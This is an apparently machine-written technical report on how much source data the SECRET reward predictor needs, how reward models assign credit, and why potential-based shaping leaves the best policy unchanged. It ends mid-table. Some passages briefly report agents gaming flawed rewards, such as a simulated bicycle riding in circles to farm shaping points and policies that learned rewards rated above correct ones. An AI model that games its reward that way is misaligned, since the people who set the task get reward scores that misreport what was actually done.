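# How much source data a learned reward model needs, and what happens to the agent when it has too little

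## Reward models, source data and how their usefulness is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulator, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Programmers often write the rule that sets the reward by hand. Where they cannot, or where rewards come too rarely for the agent to learn quickly, they can train a second program, called a reward model or reward predictor, on recorded behaviour to predict the reward, progress or quality of what an agent does. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), notes that research environments usually come with a reward built in, while many real applications have none or have one that is hard to specify.

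A reward model needs its own training data, in the form of recorded attempts at a task. This report examines how many attempts it needs before its predictions are accurate, and what happens to an agent that learns from a model trained on too few.

### An agent, three switches and a prize

*Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, uses a maze on an eight-by-eight grid to test a reward predictor called SECRET. The agent moves one square at a time, either up, down, left or right. Three squares hold switches and one holds a prize. When the agent steps on the prize, it gets a reward of +1 if it has already pressed all three switches and −1 if it has not. It gets no other rewards.

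The agent's rule for choosing moves is its policy. One attempt at the maze, recorded as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, is a trajectory or episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a prize the agent takes after 20 moves is worth about 0.82 at the start, and one it takes after 40 moves is worth about 0.67. The agent aims for a policy with the highest expected return, which in this maze means pressing the switches and reaching the prize by a short route.

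Rewards in the maze are sparse, because almost every move earns zero. If the switches and the prize lie on random squares, an agent wandering at random with unlimited time would reach the prize last in only one maze out of four, and a limit on the number of moves makes success rarer still. The reward is also delayed, since the agent may reach the first switch thirty moves before it earns anything. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often confuse the two. Actions may bring about outcomes quite often when the reward is delayed, though only after some time, whereas with a sparse reward the outcome hardly varies whatever the agent does, except in a few rare cases.

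Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Most methods give the most credit to whatever the agent did just before the reward. In the maze, they give more credit to the last few steps towards the prize than to the three switch presses that made reaching it rewarding.

Credit assignment can only start once there is a success to explain. Pignatelli and colleagues separate it from exploration, which finds the first successes, and they describe the minimum share of successful episodes that a credit assignment method needs as a fundamental open question. The number of episodes is therefore an incomplete measure of training data. Ten thousand episodes contain no positive reward to explain if the agent never reaches a prize that gives one. In a 3D environment where keys open doors, Ferret and colleagues found that random play yielded few high-reward episodes,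 if any, so they recorded a trained agent instead.

The source domain is the set of environments or tasks that supply the reward model's training data, and the source data are the episodes recorded there. The target domain is where the agent then learns with the model's help. It may be a new maze of the same kind or something less similar, such as a larger maze or one with inverted controls. The baseline is a vanilla agent, which runs the same learning algorithm with only the environment's own reward.

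### From source data to a better agent

Source data affects the agent indirectly. It determines how accurately the reward model predicts reward, the predictions are used to assign credit to particular actions, and that credit changes what the agent learns. Any of these steps can fail even when the previous one succeeds.

A reward model may predict rewards very accurately and still credit the wrong steps. If it sees the whole grid, it can predict the prize's payout from the current picture alone, because the picture shows whether any switch is still unpressed. It may then credit the present step rather than the earlier presses. Ferret and colleagues therefore cropped the model's view to the three-by-three block around the agent, so that a correct prediction has to draw on earlier steps.

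Even good credit assignment may not help the agent. SECRET uses a sample of episodes from a new maze to turn its credit into a reward there, so a square that no sampled episode visits gets no credit, however good the model is.

Many reward models have no separate credit step and only score an outcome. There is now strong evidence that accuracy in these models need not lead to learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model for a language model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still produce extremely slow learning. The agent also needs reward variance, the spread of the reward model's scores over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. A reward model that scores two likely answers 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly but hardly pushes the policy towards the better one. The time needed to gain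 a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. Because the spread depends on what the policy tends to produce, a reward model that suits one agent can make another learn very slowly. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

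Not every error does damage. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed that a wrong score makes almost no difference if the starting policy very rarely produces the output being scored. Some errors speed up learning. If the policy produces a mediocre output more often than the best one, it can settle on the mediocre output for a very long time, and a reward model that wrongly gives that output a low score prevents this. Their mathematical analysis covers a single input and a simple class of policies, so it shows that helpful errors exist but not how common they are.

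A reward model can be accurate and still train an agent unreliably, as one robot experiment shows. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. The same training with the simulator's own signal of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points with this signal, which was within the margin of error.

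The problem didn't show in the 85% figure because most failures were attempts that made little progress, which are easy to mark down. Robometer scored only 54% at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, barely better than chance. An earlier paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reported a more severe case. Its learned rewards did well on held-out test data, but the policies trained on them scored very badly on the true reward. The learned rewards still rated those policies above ones trained on the true reward.

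A data-size sweep, which retrains a model on different amounts of data with everything else held fixed, therefore has to measure the agent's learning as well as the model's accuracy.

### Adding a learned reward or substituting it

There are two ways to use a learned reward. In shaping, the agent receives the environment's reward R plus an extra term F:

R′ = R + F

SECRET works this way and uses a form of F that leaves the best policy unchanged. In the maze, a shaped agent may collect a small bonus for pressing a switch, but it still gets +1 or −1 at the prize.

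In replacement, the agent trains on the learned reward alone, as Luo and colleagues did with Robometer. Replacement is also usual when the reward model comes from demonstrations or human preferences, since there is often no other reward to add it to. Yu and colleagues also describe a weighted mixture, λ times an added reward plus (1 − λ) times the task's own reward, which becomes replacement when λ is 1. The difference between shaping and replacement matters when data is scarce.

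### Measuring the model

Plain accuracy is misleading when most steps have zero reward. If 980 of 1,000 recorded steps have zero reward, 10 have +1 and 10 have −1, a model that always predicts zero is right 98% of the time, but it is useless because it misses every nonzero reward. Class-weighted accuracy averages the share of correct predictions in each of the three classes, so the same model scores (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or one third. Random guessing among the three classes also scores one third on average. A class-weighted accuracy of 0.53 is therefore about 0.20 above chance, compared with 0.03 if there were only two classes.

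Precision and recall measure how well the model assigns credit. Precision is the share of credited steps that mattered, and recall is the share of steps that mattered that the model credited. If the agent pressed switches on moves 6, 15 and 28, and the model credits moves 6, 15, 16 and 30, then two of the four credited moves were presses, so precision is 0.5. The model credited two of the three presses, so recall is 0.67. A model that credited only move 6 would have perfect precision but a recall of one third, so neither measure is much use alone.

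Both measures require someone to know which steps mattered. The maze's designers know because they placed the switches, but in most real tasks nobody knows. The measures also require a cut-off, because a model typically gives steps graded weights. Ferret and colleagues count a step as credited if its weight exceeds 0.2. The weights behind each prediction sum to 1, so at most four steps can be credited for it.

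### Measuring the agent

The usual terms for the last link come from *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009). The paper surveys methods that carry knowledge from a source task to a target task, and compares learning with and without the transferred knowledge on several measures, each of which has a weakness.

| Measure | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
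| Early advantage ("jumpstart") | Performance at the very start in the target task | Ignores all learning after that |
| Time to threshold | Learning time needed to reach a set level of performance | Depends on the level chosen |
| Final performance | The level at which learning settles | It can be hard to tell when learning has settled |
| Total reward | Reward summed over the whole of training | Depends on how long training runs |

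Taylor and Stone also describe a transfer ratio, the gain in total reward divided by the vanilla agent's total. If the transfer agent's total is 1,000 and the vanilla agent's is 500, the ratio is 1. If both agents receive an extra point at the end of each of 500 episodes, the ratio falls to 0.5, even though their behavior hasn't changed. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a poor reward model could double the time to threshold without changing final performance. They call it negative transfer when the agent does worse with transfer than without it.

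Studies also differ in whether they count the time spent on source data. Target time covers only the learning done in the target task, while total time includes the source as well. Ferret and colleagues chose target time, arguing that the effort spent on the source is fixed while the gains add up over many target tasks, though they also report how many source episodes they used. *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar and Stone, 2018) is stricter and includes the time an agent spends on every preparatory task before it reaches a set performance on the target.

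### When a reward model pays for itself

An example with invented numbers shows how far the two ways of counting can differ. A vanilla agent needs 2,000 episodes to learn a target task, and an agent with a shaping reward needs 1,200. Training the reward model takes 5,000 source episodes and is done only once. Turning the model's credit into a shaping reward also takes 500 target episodes for each new task.

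On the agent's own learning time the saving is 800 episodes, or 40%. Charging for the 500 target episodes cuts it to 300, or 15%. On the first task, with the source data included, the shaped agent has used 6,700 episodes against the vanilla agent's 2,000. The number of tasks needed to recover the cost is

source episodes ÷ (vanilla episodes − shaped episodes − target episodes for the shaping reward)

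which is 5,000 ÷ 300, or about 16.7. After 16 tasks the model is still 200 episodes in deficit, and after 17 it has paid for itself. The sum treats all episodes as equally expensive. If the source data already exists, say as logs from earlier agents, the model is ahead from the first task.

Collecting less source data does not necessarily mean breaking even after fewer tasks. Suppose half the data, 2,500 episodes, produces a weaker model, and the agent needs 1,400 episodes per task with it. The net saving drops to 100 episodes per task, so it takes 25 tasks to make up for the source data. If the model is so weak that the agent needs 1,500 episodes or more per task, there is no net saving, and no number of tasks will make up for the source data.

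## SECRET, a reward predictor trained on 500 to 50,000 maze episodes

With too little source data, a reward model may never save an agent enough learning time to be worth training. To test how much data SECRET needs, Ferret and colleagues trained it on six datasets of 500 to 50,000 episodes from mazes with three switches and one prize, then gave its shaping reward to new agents. When SECRET had too few source episodes, its reward could slow the agents' learning, but they still learned to solve the task.

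This experiment appears in an appendix to the longer version of the paper, which Ferret and colleagues last revised in November 2019. The version in the proceedings of IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, leaves the appendix out. Ferret's doctoral thesis, *On Actions that Matter* (2022), reprints the results unchanged.

### Predicting rewards from a narrow view

SECRET first trains a neural network to predict the rewards in recorded episodes from the source domain. It then runs the network on a new sample of episodes from the target domain and uses the network's attention weights, explained below, to determine a shaping reward. Because the network shares nothing with the agent and needs only recordings, the source episodes can come from random play, expert demonstrations or the stored experience of an earlier agent.

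The network receives an episode as a sequence of steps, each with an observation and the agent's action. In the maze, the observation is the three-by-three block around the agent. A few layers turn this block into a list of numbers, combine it with the action, and add a code for the step's position in the episode. Without this code, the next component would ignore the order of the steps.

That component is a self-attention layer, the main building block of the Transformer networks behind today's language models. For each step t, it computes three lists of numbers: a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. To predict the reward at step t, the layer compares the query at t with the key of every step i up to t. This gives the attention weight α(i, t), which sets how much step i contributes to the prediction:

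α(i, t) = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of each key, and j runs over all steps up to and including t. Later steps get no weight, so the network cannot use the future to explain the past. The layer then adds up the values in these proportions:

zₜ = Σᵢ α(i, t) vᵢ

The final layers turn zₜ into three probabilities: that the reward is negative, zero or positive.

SECRET has a single attention layer with a single set of weights, so one list of numbers shows which steps went into each prediction. Attention also links distant steps directly. If the agent pressed a switch and took the prize 25 moves later, a recurrent network would have to preserve the switch press through 25 updates to its running memory.

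The network predicts only the sign of each reward. When Ferret and colleagues tried predicting the exact value, training tended to settle on poor solutions. The sign also has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the rewards.

Training minimises a class-weighted loss. For an episode of T steps, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ w(cₜ) log pₜ(cₜ)

where cₜ is the true sign of the reward at step t (−1, 0 or +1), pₜ(cₜ) is the probability the network gave to that sign, and w(cₜ) is the weight of the class. Without the weights, the network could reach a low loss by predicting zero everywhere. Ferret and colleagues set w(+1) and w(−1) to 0.499 and w(0) to 0.002, so a prize counts about 250 times as much as an ordinary move. The longer version of the paper gives w(0) as 0.02. This is probably a misprint, as the three weights add up to 1 only with 0.002.

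### Turning attention into a shaping reward

When the network correctly predicts a nonzero reward, its attention weights serve as credit. The reasoning is that the network draws on the steps that tell it most about the reward, and these should be the steps that explain it. The credit for step t is

credit(t) = Σᵢ α(t, i) rᵢ

where i runs over step t and all later steps. Suppose an agent presses switches on moves 6, 15 and 28 and takes the prize on move 33. If the attention behind the prediction for move 33 is 0.3 on each press and 0.1 on everything else, each press gets a credit of 0.3. Moves that earn zero pass nothing back, because the formula multiplies their attention by a reward of zero.

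An agent may take action a in state s more than once in an episode, so the redistributed return R(s, a) sums the credit from all of those steps.

The next step is to compute a potential function, a number for each state whose discounted change serves as the shaping reward. Ferret and colleagues record N episodes in the target maze and compute

φ(s) = (1/N) Σ R(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers every step t, in every episode, at which the agent is in state s. The credit for a move goes to the state that the move leads to, because a potential function may depend only on the state. The calculation uses the full state of the maze rather than the cropped view. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

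F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose 4 of 1,000 target episodes pass through the state just after a particular switch press and go on to win the prize, and the press gets a credit of 0.3 each time. The potential of that state is 4 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0012. An agent that arrives from a state with zero potential gets a bonus of about 0.0012, and loses it again when it moves to another state with zero potential. The bonus is tiny, but until the agent first wins the prize, bonuses like this are the only positive rewards it gets.

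The formula also passes penalties back. If the predictor attends to a move when predicting a −1, the formula lowers the potential of the state that move leads to. Ferret later summarised the method as using only the credit for positive rewards, so it is unclear whether the agents in the experiments received these negative potentials.

The potential is zero in any state that no target episode visits. An agent that moves into such a state from one with positive potential φ(s) loses φ(s), which encourages it to stay in states that the target episodes visited.

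### The maze and the key-and-door task

Ferret and colleagues' maze, Triggers, can vary in size and in its number of switches and prizes. On the eight-by-eight grid, an episode ends after 50 moves, and a move into a wall uses a turn but leaves the agent in place. Random agents produced all the source data. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, list SECRET among methods not designed for non-expert data, which doesn't fit its use of random play here.

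By default, SECRET trained its reward predictor for the maze on 40,000 source episodes, each from a different random maze. To check how well the predictor assigned credit, the team compared its attention with the moves that actually pressed switches in 5,000 episodes from new mazes. Across four combinations of one to three switches and one or two prizes, precision averaged 0.96 and recall 0.94.

The other test environment comes from DMLab, a collection of first-person 3D environments. The agent has to find keys whose colours show which doors they open. It can carry only one key, so picking up the wrong one can cut it off from later rewards. Normally each key and door earns +1, and a cake earns +50. The team removed the reward for keys to see whether SECRET would still credit the agent for picking them up. They did not crop the view, because a first-person view already hides most of the environment.

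An episode in DMLab lasts up to 900 steps, so rewards have to be credited to much earlier actions than in the maze. The source data were 10,000 episodes recorded by a trained agent. SECRET used another 1,000 episodes from the target maze to build the potential function. When the network predicted the reward for opening a door, its attention concentrated around the moment the agent had picked up the key.

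With these budgets, agents learned visibly faster with SECRET than without it in both environments. In Triggers the agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future return of every action in every state and adjusts the estimate slightly after each move. In DMLab they used PPO, a common algorithm for training neural network policies.

### Results for six amounts of source data

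For the data-size sweep, Ferret and colleagues used eight-by-eight mazes with three switches and one prize. They tested each model on new mazes of the same kind and gave its shaping reward to tabular Q-learning agents. Accuracy is class-weighted, so random guessing would score one third.

| Source episodes | Credit precision | Credit recall | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.23 ± 0.37 | 0.09 ± 0.2 | 0.53 ± 0.11 |
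| 1,000 | 0.49 ± 0.33 | 0.52 ± 0.42 | 0.65 ± 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 ± 0.30 | 0.9 ± 0.30 | 0.79 ± 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 ± 0.30 | 0.9 ± 0.30 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| 25,000 | 0.9 ± 0.30 | 0.9 ± 0.30 | 0.88 ± 0.09 |
| 50,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.83 ± 0.11 |

With 500 episodes, the models predicted rewards better than chance but credited only about one switch press in eleven. With 1,000, they credited about half. Precision improved most between 1,000 and 5,000 episodes, from 0.49 to 0.9. Increasing the number from 5,000 to 25,000 raised accuracy by 0.09 but did not improve credit assignment. For credit assignment in this maze, 5,000 episodes were therefore enough, one eighth of the default 40,000.

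The spreads show that these averages can mislead. Ferret and colleagues do not state how many models they trained at each size or what the figure after the ± sign is, but it is presumably a standard deviation. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average p, their standard deviation is at most √(p(1 − p)), a limit reached only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. The limit is 0.3 for an average of 0.9 and 0.4 for an average of 0.8, and both equal the spreads in the table.

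Credit therefore seems to have been close to all-or-nothing. The figures for 5,000 episodes are consistent with nine models in ten crediting the switches almost perfectly and one in ten missing them completely, though this is an inference. If so, the risk at 5,000 episodes is a one-in-ten chance of a useless model rather than slightly imprecise credit. The models also varied widely at 1,000 episodes, with an average recall of 0.52 and a spread of 0.42.

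The dip at 50,000 episodes is probably due to chance. Accuracy fell by 0.05, which is less than the spread at either 25,000 or 50,000 episodes. If there were ten models at each size, the fall in precision from 0.9 to 0.8 would mean one more model failed.

The paper shows the agents' results only as learning curves, without printed values. Agents learned better with more source data. Ferret and colleagues write that too little data "can slow down learning compared to a vanilla agent", but that it does not stop the agent from learning to solve the task. They do not say how large the slowdown was, which dataset sizes caused it, or at how many episodes SECRET starts to help.

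### How few successes a small dataset contains

The weak credit at 500 episodes probably comes from having too few successful episodes. The paper does not report how often a random agent pressed all three switches and then took the prize within 50 moves. If it did so once in 100 episodes, 500 episodes would include only about five successes.

A dataset of 500 episodes would then contain about five successes, each in a different maze, though about one such dataset in eight would have two or fewer. Larger datasets would contain about 10 successes in 1,000 episodes, 50 in 5,000 and 500 in 50,000. Episodes in which the agent takes the prize too early would be much more common, so the training data would include many penalties but very few examples of how to avoid one.

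At this assumed rate, credit became reliable somewhere between 10 and 50 successes. If the real rate was 1 in 20, the range would be 50 to 250. The 5,000-episode figure therefore applies to random play in this maze. A more skilled agent would succeed more often, so far fewer of its episodes might be enough, but the sweep did not test this.

### Accurate predictions with misplaced credit

In the sweep, accuracy and credit improved together, at least up to 5,000 episodes. But another experiment in the appendix shows that accuracy can't stand in for credit. Accuracy would have been a convenient substitute because measuring it doesn't require knowing which steps mattered. In this experiment, Ferret and colleagues changed how much of the maze the network sees, again with three switches and one prize.

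| View | Credit precision | Credit recall | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.0 ± 0 | 1.0 ± 0 | 0.67 ± 0.06 |
| 5×5 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.02 |
| 7×7 | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |
| Whole maze | 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |

The most accurate model, which had the 5×5 view, credited only 38% of the presses, while the least accurate, which had the 3×3 view, credited every press and nothing else.

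Ferret calls the underlying problem "explaining away". Later observations contain information about earlier actions, so the later steps can get the credit. Cropping the view removes this information but makes prediction harder.

A model can have perfect credit scores and an accuracy of only 0.67 because the credit scores cover only steps where the agent earned a positive reward, while accuracy weights all three classes equally. Mistakes on ordinary moves lower accuracy without affecting the credit scores. They don't affect the shaping reward either, because a reward of zero passes no credit back. One third of the accuracy score therefore depends on predictions that make no difference to the agent.

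A network with no memory could also score 0.67. The 3×3 view shows when the agent is about to step on the prize, so the network can always distinguish prize moves from ordinary ones. If it predicts −1 for every prize, it gets all the zeros and penalties right and all the positive rewards wrong, for an average accuracy of (1 + 1 + 0)/3. An accuracy of about 0.67 therefore doesn't show whether the network assigns credit perfectly or not at all.

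Accuracy is also hard to compare between experiments. With the 3×3 view, it is 0.67 in this test but 0.79 to 0.88 in the source-data sweep for datasets of 5,000 episodes or more. Ferret and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Changing the class weight for zero rewards, while keeping w(+1) and w(−1) at 1, produced a milder version of the same pattern.

| Weight of zero rewards | Credit precision | Credit recall | Prediction accuracy |
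|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 0.59 ± 0.27 | 0.72 ± 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.72 ± 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 ± 0 | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.04 |

As the weight of zero rewards fell, recall rose from 0.59 to 0.95 while accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.65. The drop in accuracy is within the spreads, but accuracy did not reflect the large improvement in credit. The agents also learned better with the lower weights. The choice of loss can therefore greatly affect credit, even when the amount of data stays the same.

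### Poor credit that still helped

Credit precision does not reliably predict the agent's learning either. Ferret and colleagues report that in the test with different views, the shaping reward sped up learning even when precision was low. With the two widest views, precision was at most 0.10 and recall at most 0.03. The models trained on only 500 source episodes had higher precision (0.23) and recall (0.09), yet too little source data could make agents learn more slowly than a vanilla agent.

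The paper does not explain this difference. The reason may be that precision counts all misplaced credit as equally wrong, although some of it is harmless. If a network that receives the whole maze as input credits the winning move itself, it adds a bonus to a state that the agent should reach anyway. A network trained on only a handful of successes may credit arbitrary moves, and the bonuses then draw the agent towards irrelevant parts of the maze.

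Precision also falls when the model assigns credit one move before a switch press, which counts as an error even though it leads the agent to almost the same place. In DMLab, Ferret and colleagues found that shifting the credit for a key by one step did not perceptibly change the shaping reward.

The models with wide views also predicted rewards better, with an accuracy of about 0.75, against 0.53 for the models with 500 episodes. SECRET ignores any reward it predicts wrongly, so a less accurate model passes back fewer rewards. Misdirected bonuses are a more likely cause of the slowdown than missing ones, because an agent with fewer bonuses should behave more like a vanilla agent, and no worse than one. Confirming this would take an experiment that compares where the credit falls in each case.

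### Episodes from the target maze

SECRET also needs target data, because the potential function comes from episodes in the maze the agent is about to learn. Ferret and colleagues tried 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 of these episodes, and again plotted the agents' returns without printing the values. They report that the number of target episodes mattered, but less than the number of source episodes.

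Having too few target episodes probably harms the agent differently from having too little source data. At the assumed success rate of 1 in 100, a sample of 100 target episodes contains one success on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Without a success, no state gets a positive potential, so the agent learns largely unaided and is about as slow as a vanilla agent. With too little source data, the potentials may be positive in the wrong places, which can make the agent even slower.

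The weaker effect of target data matters because every new maze requires new target episodes. If a few hundred are nearly as good as 10,000, each additional maze requires little new data. Without numbers for the learning curves, though, we can't tell how much a small sample slows learning.

### Larger mazes and inverted controls

All the results so far come from new mazes of the same kind as the source mazes. Ferret and colleagues also tested SECRET in two target domains that differed from the source, using 40,000 source episodes each time.

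The first was a twelve-by-twelve maze with one switch and either one or two prizes, after training on eight-by-eight mazes. An image of the whole larger maze is too big for a network built for the smaller grid, so the team could not reuse a trained agent directly. SECRET's cropped view is the same size in both mazes. Agents with the shaping reward outperformed vanilla agents from early in training and levelled off at a higher performance. Since this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the vanilla agents had probably not found that policy by the end of training.

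The second test swapped up with down and left with right in the controls. The grid was eight by eight, with one switch and one or two prizes. The agents were deep Q-networks, which replace the table of Q-learning with a neural network. The comparison included agents that learned from scratch and agents that started with the weights of a network trained on the source mazes. The inherited weights could slow an agent down, presumably because it had to unlearn its old movements, while the shaping reward only helped.

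In both tests, the network's attention still peaked at the switches, even when inverted controls gave each action the opposite effect. Ferret suggests that SECRET's credit assignment copes with this change because it relies more on observations than on actions. The potential function should also help, because it attaches the bonus to the state after a switch press, and that state is worth reaching whichever button leads there.

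These results show that credit can transfer to a somewhat different task when source data is plentiful. The team varied the amount of source data only when testing on mazes of the same kind, so it is unknown whether a model trained on 5,000 episodes would transfer as well to a larger maze.

### Costs and limits

The time agents spend learning in the target domain understates how much data SECRET needs. In the maze, 40,000 source episodes of up to 50 moves each add up to as many as 2 million moves. By comparison, the deep Q-networks in the test with inverted controls took 250,000 moves to phase out most of their random exploration. In DMLab, the source data could total 9 million steps, and the 1,000 target episodes could add another 900,000 for each maze.

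Using SECRET in DMLab also requires first training the agent that records the episodes. Ferret and colleagues used this agent to record the target episodes as well, so a capable agent already existed for the maze that the new agent had to learn. The experiment shows that SECRET's credit is useful in a more complex environment, but not that it would help with a maze that no agent can yet handle.

The DMLab experiment also relied on information that the new agent did not have. A potential function takes the agent's state as input, and a first-person view doesn't show this state directly. The team built the states by hand from the agent's position, rounded to a coarse grid, and the key it was carrying. They acknowledge that this makes the method less general and suggest estimating the state instead.

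*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that SECRET and most similar methods have to train an additional predictive model, which makes them considerably more complicated. For language models, it proposes using the attention weights of the existing reward model instead.

Pignatelli and colleagues class SECRET with other methods that divide a return among earlier steps. They find that these methods consistently beat ordinary temporal-difference learning, which passes value back one step at a time, but that none is formally guaranteed to do so. The evidence for SECRET is therefore experimental, and the only experiments that varied the amount of data were run in small mazes with three switches and one prize.

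## Why a poor shaping reward slows an agent without changing the best policy

When SECRET had too little source data, its shaping reward could make agents learn more slowly than vanilla agents, but they still learned to solve the maze. The reward has the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the potential function. Adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best, even when Φ is bad, but a bad Φ can make the agent take longer to find that policy.

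### Bonuses that cancel out

Other kinds of shaping reward can change the best policy. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the shaping theorem, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, a programmer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent can gain points forever by going back and forth without reaching the goal. Researchers ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a learning agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

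A potential function removes the gain from moving back and forth. If Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward still scores 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the programmer added the shaping reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds in general. If F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof for a single episode takes only a few lines. Suppose the episode passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and earns the return G without shaping. With shaping, its return is

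G′ = G + (γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁))

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens to every potential in the middle of the episode, which leaves

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the middle term disappears too. The only difference left is Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions can't affect. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

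This argument holds even if Φ is not sensible. In a three-move episode with γ = 1 and potentials of 5, −40, 700 and finally 0, the shaping rewards are −45, +740 and −700, which add up to −5. Any other route from the same start to an end state also gets a total of −5. The best policy would therefore stay the same even if a reward model produced potentials that were wrong in every state.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about how the environment works, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Rewards that people or language models write freely can therefore change it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that its rewards, which a language model wrote, carry no such guarantee. For instance, a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes over finishing the task.

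### A poor potential as a poor first guess

The theorem does not cover how fast an agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes exactly how a potential affects learning in Q-learning, the algorithm used in most of the SECRET experiments.

After each move, Q-learning adjusts Q(s, a), its estimate for taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

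Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The term in brackets estimates the error in the old value from the agent's latest step.

Wiewiora compares two agents. The first starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. On their first move, the first agent's error includes the extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which come from its reward. The second agent's error includes the same terms because its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). Both agents therefore make the same adjustment. Their estimates still differ by Φ(s) afterwards, so the same reasoning applies to every later move.

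The difference Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest estimate. Given the same experience, the two agents choose their next action with the same probabilities under the usual rules for choosing actions. One such rule is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks at random on a fraction ε of moves and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

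A potential from a poorly trained reward model is therefore equivalent to a bad set of starting estimates. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting point if the learning rate falls in a suitable way. The agent must also keep trying every action. This explains why the SECRET agents with little source data could still solve the maze but could be slow to learn how.

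### A worked example

In a simple example task, each episode has two moves. From the start, a bad action leads to a worthless state and a good action leads to a state worth 1. The second move, from either state, earns 0 or 1 and ends the episode. A badly trained reward model reverses the potentials of these two states, giving Φ = 1 to the worthless state and Φ = 0 to the valuable one. The start also has a potential of 0. The agent's learning rate and exploration rate ε are both 0.1, the values Ferret and colleagues used for tabular Q-learning. The discount factor γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

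By Wiewiora's result, we can replace the shaping reward with a starting value of 1 for the worthless state. Each visit moves this value a tenth of the way towards its true value of 0, so after n visits it is 0.9ⁿ. The value takes 22 visits to fall below 0.1.

Suppose the agent takes the bad action first. Its estimate for that action takes longer to correct, because the agent updates that estimate using its value for the worthless state, which is also still too high.

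| Times the agent has taken the bad action | Value of the worthless state | Estimate for the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 0.005 | 0.026 |

Meanwhile the agent tries the good action on only 5% of visits to the start, because it picks at random on 10% of visits and half of those picks are the good action. Its estimate for the good action is still 0 after the first try, because it has only just learned that the next state is valuable. The estimate is 0.01 after two tries and 0.028 after three. An agent that has tried the good action three times switches to it once it has taken the bad one 51 times.

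How long the switch takes depends on when the agent happens to explore. The table below shows how many more times, on average, the agent visits the start after a first bad move until the good action has the higher estimate. The agent breaks ties at random.

| Potential | Further visits, on average |
|---|---|
| Correct: 1 for the valuable state | 2 |
| None (vanilla agent) | 4 |
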